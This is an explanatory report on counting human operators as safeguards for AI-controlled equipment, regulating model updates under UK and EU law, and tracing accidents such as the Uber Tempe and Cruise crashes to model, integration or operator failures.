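Automation that does more of the work can also make people slower to step in. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half, the automation only highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other, and for the other half it resolved these conflicts itself. In both groups the automation missed 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve. Students with the more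 capable automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them, although they did not miss significantly more. Real automation usually fails much less often than one time in five, so the experiment may understate how unprepared people are when it fails.

Research on cars has produced most of the figures on takeover times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take over from an automated car when the car signals them to. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which the mean time before the driver consciously steered or braked ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 550 metres in 19.79 seconds.

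The average time is a poor basis for design because some drivers take much longer. Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers more time than they need improves results, but warning them far too early makes results worse, partly because they may take the warning for a false alarm.

Taking over does not immediately make the situation safer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars with driver assistance that the driver must supervise all the time. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum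 about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

Some of this narrowing would have happened anyway, since the gap was already closing. The study also cannot show what the assistance would have done if the driver had left it on. But most of these drivers were not caught by surprise, since in about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged. A designer who counts the driver as a safeguard therefore has to allow time for the braking to take effect as well as for the driver to react.

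None of these studies covers a technician who meets a real emergency once in several years. The owner can learn more about how such a technician would respond from an unannounced drill in the boiler room than from published averages.

### Blame and the nearest human

Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the operator's expense.

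Her first main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission criticised the plant's management and design, but concluded that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

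The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped when the angle of attack became so steep that the computer rejected the reading, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew before the crash that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft, but not on this one.

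Her most useful point for drawing a boundary is that an autopilot's certificate covers the software but not the handover to the pilot. Under the rules she describes, the autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its specification, so only the pilot can have failed. A vendor could do the same in the boiler room by certifying the AI controller on the assumption that a technician will respond to every alarm.

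The evidence has limits, some of which Elish points out. She chose a few well-known accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often blame is misplaced. The operators' actions did make both accidents worse. She studies public perception, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample in which the press blamed the computer for overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine in the 1980s. Investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time that story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose.

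Later events give the argument mixed support. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, early attention focused on the safety driver, but in the Benavides case in 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable along with the driver. The argument is best read as a warning about what happens when nobody has checked the operator's task in advance.

### How Britain divides the duties

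Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally while its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that is safe only while somebody watches the road fails this test, so a manufacturer cannot rely on the driver's vigilance to make up for weaknesses in the software.

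The Act then divides the duties between three parties:

| Party | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, a company named for each authorised vehicle | Making sure that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test |
| Licensed operator, for journeys without a user-in-charge | Detecting and responding to problems during the journey |
| User-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who could control it but is not doing so | Taking over when the vehicle demands it, and a driver's other legal duties |

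A vehicle may demand that the user-in-charge take over. The government must set requirements designed to ensure that the person can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare, and that the vehicle keeps driving safely in the meantime. The vehicle must also signal again when the time runs out, and deal safely with the situation if the person has not responded. The automatic gas valve with its 20-minute delay follows the same principle.

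Under the Act, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself. This immunity ends when the time for taking over runs out, unless the offence results from the vehicle's failure to deal safely with the user's lack of response. A user who takes over remains protected from the consequences of what the vehicle did before, as long as they then drive as a careful and competent driver would. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or offences that concern the user's own condition, such as being drunk.

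This protects the nearest human better than the aviation rule does, but not completely. A defendant has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the period for taking over had not ended. Much of the evidence is likely to be in the company's data.

Most of this has not yet taken effect. The official text, updated to June 2026, lists all of Part 1 as not in force, and Part 1 creates both the authorised entity and the licensed operator. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported in July that much of the framework still depended on secondary legislation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and the consultation on the draft statement ran until 9 September.

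Some parts of the Automated Vehicles Act already apply. Stricter rules on tampering with automated vehicles have been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. The law has allowed permits for automated passenger services since 15 May. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" to market vehicles that are not officially recognised as self-driving. The Wikipedia article *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives late 2027 as the date for full operation.

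### Conditions for counting a person as a safeguard

Anyone affected by the installation belongs in its hazard analysis, but an analyst should credit a person with reducing the risk only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A distinct alarm calls for the response, so that nobody has to notice the problem by watching a screen.
2. The alarm does not share a sensor, computer or power supply with whatever has failed, and the person did not cause the failure.
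3. The slowest person on the rota, at the worst hour of the week, can finish within half the time available.
4. The person has written instructions, the means to act, and the authority to stop the equipment without asking anyone.
5. The person can see whether the action has worked.
6. Recent drills, including unannounced ones, support the claimed success rate.
7. The designers have decided what the equipment will do if nobody responds, and the remaining risk is acceptable.

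The credit should normally be no more than a factor of ten, and the analyst should not count the same person twice in one sequence of events. In the boiler plant, the weekday technician can meet the conditions, but the on-call technician fails the third. A driver who must supervise an assisted car fails the first and often the third.

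## Updates, retraining and retrofits that change the system

A drill in March shows how well the boiler staff can respond with the alarms, burner and controller they had at the time. Suppose the vendor sends a new model in April that runs the burner with less air, so carbon monoxide would reach a dangerous level upstairs 20 minutes after the alarm instead of 40. The weekday technician still needs 11 minutes to respond, which is now more than half the available time. A list of the plant's parts would not show this change.

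A test report, an approval or a scope statement needs a date and a version as well as a list of parts. The version should cover the model's parameters, the controller program, its fixed limits and the safeguard's settings, because a change to any of them can alter how the burner operates. A checksum, a short code calculated from the installed files, is stronger evidence of the version than a number typed into a form, because it changes when the files do.

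### Four kinds of change

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that may remain valid | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor installs a new model version | Tests of the old model, alone or in control; the record of how often the safeguard acted | Tests of the sensors, gas valve and safeguard | The vendor; the owner only if the vendor or the control panel reports it |
| The model learns during operation | The same tests, gradually and differently at each site | Tests of whatever restricts the model from outside | Whoever keeps and compares copies of the model |
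| The plant or its use changes | Site tests; the vendor's assumptions about the plant | Tests of the model on recordings, if the plant still resembles them | The owner and site staff |
| A contractor adds AI to old equipment | Staff drills; the demand rate assumed for the safeguard; the equipment maker's assessment of the old controls | Pressure tests and inspections of the boilers | The contractor |

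The party that makes a change often doesn't hold the evidence that the change invalidates. If the owner replaces the boiler-room fan, the vendor's simulations may no longer match the plant, and the vendor has no way of knowing. A change in use can be just as hard to see. Waymo's remote checks worked in San Francisco when its fleet was smaller, but the fleet's growth made that experience outdated without any change to a car.

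A change to one system can also affect another that nobody has changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives a hypothetical example from a hospital. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate, but the second was validated on the old estimates and may now give worse warnings. In the boiler plant, a better correction for the ageing oxygen sensor could likewise worsen the output of a model trained on the uncorrected readings.

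### Learning during operation and performance drift

Models may keep learning in service only at usage level D, where they cannot affect the safety function. The introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives the main reason for this limit. Engineers verify and validate a particular behaviour, and a model that keeps improving gradually moves away from it, so the test report no longer describes the model in use.

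According to the introduction, further learning can also give too much weight to common conditions and too little to rare but critical ones. Suppose the boilers run for 4,000 hours in a winter, 20 of them in severe cold. A model that learns from all these hours can lower its average error by fitting the other 3,980 better, even if it gets worse in the severe cold, when the burner works hardest.

Freezing the model before deployment avoids this problem, but the plant or building around it still changes as burners get dirty, sensors age and tenants come and go. The resulting loss of accuracy is called performance drift. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela et al., 2022) trained four standard kinds of model on data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and tested them on later data. Quality declined over time in 91% of cases. Some models stayed accurate for a long time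 and then failed abruptly, so a model's accuracy in its first year is a poor guide to its accuracy in later years.

Those tests used historical records, so the 91% figure cannot be applied to installed controllers. By contrast, energy savings from DeepMind's data-centre cooling system, described earlier, rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% some nine months later as the system gathered more data, according to the company. Even though this was an improvement, it meant that the system's behaviour at launch was a poor guide to its later behaviour.

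The boiler vendor can detect drift in safety far sooner than a single owner because it can count trips at all 200 plants. It should see about 50 trips in an average six months. If a new version raised the demand rate by half, the vendor should see about 75, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. An initial trial at 20 plants would not reveal the increase quickly, because the vendor would be comparing about 5 trips with 7 or 8. A small trial can reveal gross errors, but to find a moderate rise in risk the vendor also needs to count near misses.

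### Changes agreed in advance

The AI Act permits some learning and updating without a new assessment. As Schnurr explains, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" under Article 3(23) if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Under Article 43(4), if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

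The AI Act is therefore more permissive here than TR 5469. It would let a boiler controller at usage level C keep learning on site if the provider had planned the changes, whereas TR 5469 would require the vendor to train it beforehand. The vendor in our example retrains the model remotely, so it would rely mainly on the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23).

The US Food and Drug Administration has a more developed arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the planned modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan for the boiler controller could say:

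1. The vendor may retrain the model's parameters, but may not change its inputs, the fixed limits or the fallback to a fixed ratio.
2. Each version must pass the same closed-loop tests, including very cold mornings, and a trial on a real burner.
3. No version may raise the demand rate on the safeguard above 0.5 a year.
4. The owner must approve the installation, and site staff must be able to restore the previous version.
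5. If a version exceeds a limit in service, the vendor withdraws it and reports the result to the owner.

The third point sets a fixed limit because small increases can accumulate across versions. If the plan instead let each version raise the demand rate by up to 10% over the previous one, the rate could rise from 0.5 to about 1.07 a year after eight versions. Every update would comply with the plan, but the safeguard would have to act more than twice as often as the assessor had assumed. The rate would also exceed once a year, the limit above which the earlier risk calculation no longer applies.

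Schnurr suggests that the Commission could require a periodic check on whether small updates add up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden. Schnurr otherwise favours leaving routine updates outside the regime. Apple and Microsoft, which are members of CERRE and contributed support or input to the series, would benefit from that exemption, although the paper states that its views are the author's own. For equipment that can poison people, the periodic check seems worth the extra burden, particularly as the vendor already has the trip counts.

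Providers also choose how broad to make the initial assessment. A broad plan covers more updates but should need more evidence at the start. If the vendor wrote only that it "may retrain the model to improve performance", an assessor would have nothing to test and should not accept the retraining as a planned change.

### Who becomes the provider under Article 25

After a substantial modification, the law treats the system as new, and it needs another conformity assessment. The provider can reuse tests of anything the change did not affect, according to the EU's general guide to product rules. Article 25 determines who the provider is. In the amended text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three ways:

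- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A separate rule covers manufacturers of products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as gas appliances. If a high-risk AI system is a safety component of such a product, the manufacturer is the provider when the AI is sold with the product under the manufacturer's name or enters service under that name after the product's sale. A boiler maker that offers another company's controller as its own upgrade kit therefore takes on the provider's duties.

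#### What the first provider and suppliers must share

When another party becomes the provider under one of the three rules, the first provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union's July amendment specified that this help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation. For the boiler controller, this could mean a warning that the model is unreliable at loads below 20%, and a way to run it on a test rig.

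Suppliers have a similar duty under Article 25(4). A company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information, access and other help it will give. The amendment also made breaches of either duty punishable by fines. The Commission could still narrow these duties for gas appliances, because Article 25 is among the provisions it can limit for Section A products.

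The first provider does not have to help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This wording fits a system that was not originally high-risk. A vendor whose controller is already high-risk could hardly rely on this exception after a contractor modifies or rebrands the controller, because the contractor has not changed it into a high-risk system.

The opt-out is also badly drafted. Its stated purpose is only to remove the duty to cooperate and hand over documents, but it disapplies the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role. The narrower reading makes more sense, because a company that forbids high-risk use should not end up with more responsibility than one that allows it. Schnurr also finds it unclear whether a provider needs technical barriers as well as a written restriction, and whether it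 still has a supplier's duties under Article 25(4), which has no such opt-out.

Those who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written agreement, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. If the boiler vendor uses an open-source library for its neural network, the volunteers who maintain the library do not have to give the vendor documents or test access, so the vendor has to verify for itself that the library works.

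The exemption probably covers a small open-source model that predicts flue-gas oxygen, though this is less clear. The duty lists "AI model" separately from "components", and the exemption mentions only components. But the exemption explicitly excludes general-purpose models, which would be largely unnecessary if no model could be a component.

### A contractor who fits the controller to old boilers

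Suppose a heating contractor installs the AI controller on 15-year-old boilers. Assuming that the controller is high-risk unless the table says otherwise, the result depends on what the contractor does:

| Installation | Likely provider | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor follows the vendor's instructions and keeps the vendor's name | Vendor | None of the three cases applies |
| The contractor sells the controller under its own brand | Contractor, unless a contract allocates the duties differently | Article 25(1)(a) |
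| The contractor loosens the fixed limits to save more fuel, which the vendor's assessment did not foresee | Contractor, if the change affects compliance | Article 25(1)(b) |
| The contractor connects a tool that only displayed ratios, and was not high-risk, to the gas valve | Contractor, if the tool becomes high-risk | Article 25(1)(c) |
| The controller enters service as the boiler maker's own upgrade | Boiler maker | Article 25(3)(b) |

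The third case is harder if the contractor leaves the cabinet alone but replaces the oxygen sensor with the analyser that also serves the burner safeguard. One cracked tube can then give both the AI and the safeguard false readings, as in the dangerous arrangement from the earlier calculation. Article 3(23) refers to a change "to an AI system". If the sensor is part of the AI system, the contractor may have made a substantial modification and become the provider. The contractor hasn't changed the AI system if the sensor is part of the surroundings, although the danger is the same. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system leave the boundary between system and surroundings unclear.

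Once the contractor has become the provider, the vendor may still send a new model to the cabinet every few months. The contractor would then be legally responsible for a system whose behaviour another company can suddenly change. Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a modifier to notify the original provider, so the vendor may not know that the fixed limits have changed. The contractor should therefore block remote updates until both companies have agreed who will test them.

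Article 25 will apply to the boiler controller from August 2028. Older systems are exempt until they undergo a significant design change, which recital 177 of the Act treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A retrained model sent remotely in 2029 could therefore bring an old installation under the high-risk rules for the first time.

### The tests for machinery and vehicles

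Article 25 of the AI Act does not apply to AI in machinery or vehicles, because the laws covering them are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Article 25 is also missing from the European Union's list of AI Act provisions that the new machinery rules must reflect. A contractor who adds AI to a factory press may therefore have to secure documents, information about failure modes and test access by contract.

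The Machinery Regulation, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has its own definition of substantial modification. The change may be physical or digital, but it must meet all of these conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
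3. It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong.

The third condition makes the test narrower than the AI Act's. Suppose an unplanned software update makes a robot arm move faster. If people nearby now need a light curtain wired into the robot's safety controls, the update is a substantial modification. If the update instead makes an existing protective stop act five times as often, the risk rises, as it did in the boiler plant, but nobody has to add a guard, so the update probably falls outside the definition.

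Anyone who carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations, except private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use. On a production line, these obligations can be limited to the machine whose safety is affected. Importers and distributors face a stricter test, since they become manufacturers if they modify a product so that its compliance "might be affected". A dealer and an independent contractor could therefore install the same update with different legal results.

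Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years, but only to authorities that request it. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, including changes the machine makes while learning, if they could lead to a hazardous situation.

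UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires vehicle manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. For each update, they consider whether the approval documents need changing, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the vehicle's approval. They also record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. According to the software company itemis, the rules cover updates made in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

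An identifier called an RXSWIN represents the vehicle software relevant to approval under a particular UN regulation, such as the one on steering. The manufacturer must be able to show which software versions it covers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the UN vehicle forum has since adopted a revised version of that regulation. A summary of the proposed revision on the same site says manufacturers who update registered vehicles would need an identifier for every approval they assess during the process, unless they plan no updates for that system.

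This approach would suit the boiler plant, because the vendor would have to ask before each release, instead of after an accident, whether the old test results still apply. But it works only when somebody issues an update. A model that adjusted itself between updates could change without a new identifier, and the conditions in which the car drives could also change without one.

### The Commission's missing guidelines

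Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. In December 2025, the Commission said its AI Office would develop several sets of guidelines in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*. The Commission's list, reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes both subjects. Schnurr described the guidelines as forthcoming in June 2026, and neither set seems to have appeared by early December. The amended Article 96 sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law, but the July amendment added none for the guidelines on Article 25 or substantial modification.

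Until they appear, Schnurr points to guidance from related fields as a model. EU guidance on medical devices includes a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes. The question in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, is whether an update introduces new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The boiler vendor could answer that question for each new model by comparing the model's demand rate, air margin and failure modes with those in the original assessment. It could then send the comparison to the owner before installing the update.

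## Tracing an accident to the model, the integration or the operator

If the vendor skips that comparison and the next model lets carbon monoxide into the building, an investigator has to establish whether the cause was the model, the way contractors connected it to the plant, or the people who run the plant. Often it is more than one of these.

### Four questions about each part

The investigator first reconstructs the event on a single clock, including the parts that seem to have worked. If there was more than one harm, such as a first impact and a later one, each needs its own analysis. The investigator then asks four questions about each part, counting people and organisations as parts:

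1. Did it meet its specification?
2. Did the specification suit the situation?
3. Did the other parts use its output as its designers had assumed?
4. If it went wrong, should another safeguard have caught the error, and did it?

The answers separate three kinds of failure:

- In a model failure, the model receives sound inputs in conditions it was meant for, but misses its specification, or meets one that left out something its task plainly required.
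- In an integration failure, the parts do not fit together. For example, a false reading reaches the model, another part uses the model's output in an unforeseen way, or a safeguard is absent, inactive or blind to the same fault.
- In an operator failure, a person or organisation running the installation does not do an assigned task, despite having the time, information and means to do it. If the task was impossible, the fault lies in the design, so this is an integration failure.

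An ordinary breakdown, such as a snapped valve spring, is none of these, but the fourth question still applies to it.

Suppose the cracked sampling tube from the earlier calculation leads to a poisoning. The model did not fail, because it calculated a sensible ratio from a false oxygen reading. The technician did not fail either, because there was no alarm to respond to. The crack was an ordinary breakdown, but letting one tube serve both the AI and the safeguard was an integration failure by the installer, because it meant nothing could catch the error.

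The investigator can check whether the model failed by rerunning the same version with the true oxygen value. If the new ratio is safe, the false reading explains the error. If the ratio is still unsafe, the model failed as well.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its experimental driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines the probable causes of transport accidents but does not assign blame, published the official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

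The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
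| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

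The braking rules made things worse. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, the software did not brake for one second. Uber added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

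The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The delay, the gentle slowing and the loss of tracking history were part of the design, so an investigator who asked only the first question would find no fault with most of the software. An investigator who also asked the second would find that Uber knew about a situation that its software's specification left out, because its safety drivers had occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block and their training covered it. If trained models did the classifying, the repeated misclassification was a model failure.

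#### Braking that nobody replaced

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated its emergency braking system on 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but the British test organisation Thatcham Research got similar results with a real car and a moving dummy. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its capabilities. This was an integration failure, even though Uber had a technical reason for the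 decision.

#### The driver and the company

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time. She had the time and means to do her task, and company rules forbade phone use, so this was an operator failure.

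Uber, which employed the operator, had also failed. About five months before the accident, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had no safety division and no company-wide safety plan.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. That ranking is debatable. More than half of the report's 19 findings concern Uber's design decisions, oversight or safety culture, and the agency says that people are very poor at monitoring automation. But the driver had started a television show before setting off, which was more than a lapse in concentration, so Elish's warning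 about blame falling on the nearest human only partly fits this case.

Under the four questions, the model, the integration and the operator all failed. Uber's later changes suggest that fixing any one of several parts might have prevented the crash. The company kept each object's tracking history, allowed for people crossing anywhere, removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking switched on and put a second person back in the car. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

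### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian at a San Francisco junction and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

Cruise (2024) released two reviews it had commissioned, a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent and a legal review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew harsher conclusions about the car.

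#### The first impact

Exponent attributed the Cruise car's collision with the pedestrian to the Nissan that had thrown her into the car's path. It calculated that a human driver would probably not have avoided her either. Quinn Emanuel went further and wrote that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan.

Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but incomplete, since a driverless car has to cope with other people's mistakes. The Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian for more than 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. While she crossed its lane, the Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its planning software did not account for what such a collision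 might do.

Exponent's figures give some support to Koopman. The car could have avoided her by braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, which was about when she landed in its lane. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, so if the car had treated that collision as a reason to brake, it would have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision.

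The Nissan's driver remains the main cause of the first impact. The Cruise car's contribution was a weakness in its specification, because nobody had designed it to account for the possibility that an accident in the next lane could spread into its own.

#### The dragging

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The car dragged the pedestrian because of a chain of false information:

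1. Just before contact, the front of the car blocked most of the lidar's view of her, and only her raised leg remained visible.
2. The tracking data therefore gave her position wrongly.
3. From that data, the collision detection subsystem concluded that something had hit the car's side.
4. For a side impact, the rules called for pulling over in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have required an emergency stop.
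5. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had that lane's edge mislabelled, so the software kept looking for a place to stop.

The car began moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. It stopped for good only because the pedestrian's body made the car's wheels slip, which triggered a malfunction monitor. Without that monitor, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

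This accident was mostly an integration failure, because one part after another acted on a false input. The tracking error may also have been a model failure, but Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the tracking subsystem was learned.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and it came to rest about four seconds later. They had almost no time to act, so they did not fail as operators. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their approval before moving at all, which would have given them a task they could perform.

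#### What neither review examined

Exponent excluded Cruise's safety systems and culture from its work. Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators, and left the safety of the cars to people with engineering expertise. Each limit was reasonable for that reviewer, but as a result neither reviewer examined how the company managed safety. In Tempe, a single investigation had covered the software, the driver and the company.

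Both reviewers also worked for the company under scrutiny, and Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied. Bryant Walker Smith noted at Stanford CIS that the law firm's clients included Cruise's owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. This is a reason to treat the choice of questions with caution, but it does not make the timeline wrong, and Koopman relied on the timeline for his criticism.

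### The fuel tank at Buncefield

The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot near London on 11 December 2005 involved no AI, but the depot's tanks, like the boiler plant, had one instrument for control and a separate device for protection. British regulators reported in 2011 that the level gauge on a petrol tank had stuck during filling, so the level shown in the control room stopped rising. The gauge's alarms relied on the same reading, so they did not sound.

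A separate high-level switch should then have stopped the flow. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but nobody had fitted one because the supplier had not told the installer or the site what the padlock was for. Petrol overflowed, and its vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

The stuck gauge was an ordinary breakdown. The switch was an integration failure, since it could have worked but the people who installed and tested it never received essential information. The company running the site had also failed as an operator, because the gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months and the fault remained. An AI controlling the filling would have received the same false level and kept pumping, and an investigator who examined only the AI would have found nothing wrong with it.

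### Records that an investigator needs

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The model's inputs, as it received them, and its outputs | Whether the error began in the model or before it |
| The exact versions of the model, control program, maps and settings | Whether a rerun reproduces the event |
| Commands to the equipment, and what the equipment did | Whether the equipment obeyed |
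| The state of every safeguard, including bypasses | Whether something else should have caught the error |
| Alarms, screens and staff actions, with times | Whether a person had the time and information to respond |
| Specifications, hazard analyses and assumptions of use | Whether a part did its job, and whether it was the right job |
| Training, staffing, supervision and earlier near misses | Whether the organisation knew about the problem |
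| The damaged parts themselves | Faults that left no digital trace, such as a cracked tube |

No single record is enough to trace an accident. In Tempe, the driver told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet and that her own phone was in her purse, but the tablet's log and the streaming service's records contradicted her. Video can also mislead. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward dashcam recording only about two seconds before the impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than the recording suggests.

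In San Francisco, the first problem was that people at first watched only part of the video. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but ended before the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel's review, the full 45-second video became available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified staff only at 6:28 a.m., after processing the rest of the car's data. By then, senior staff had spent much of the night correcting news reports that blamed Cruise's car. In meetings with regulators later that day, they played or tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections interfered, and they did not mention the dragging themselves.

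An independent recorder helps investigators. In Tempe, Volvo's own modules had recorded the car's movements, so investigators could check Uber's data against them. The boiler's safeguard should likewise keep a log separate from the AI cabinet, and the clocks of the two systems need to agree to within a second or so. After an accident, the owner should also block remote updates at once, because a new version could overwrite the model that the investigator needs to rerun.

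### How a recall names a defect

A recall report is often the only public finding about an automated vehicle's fault. In the United States, the manufacturer files the report and NHTSA publishes it.

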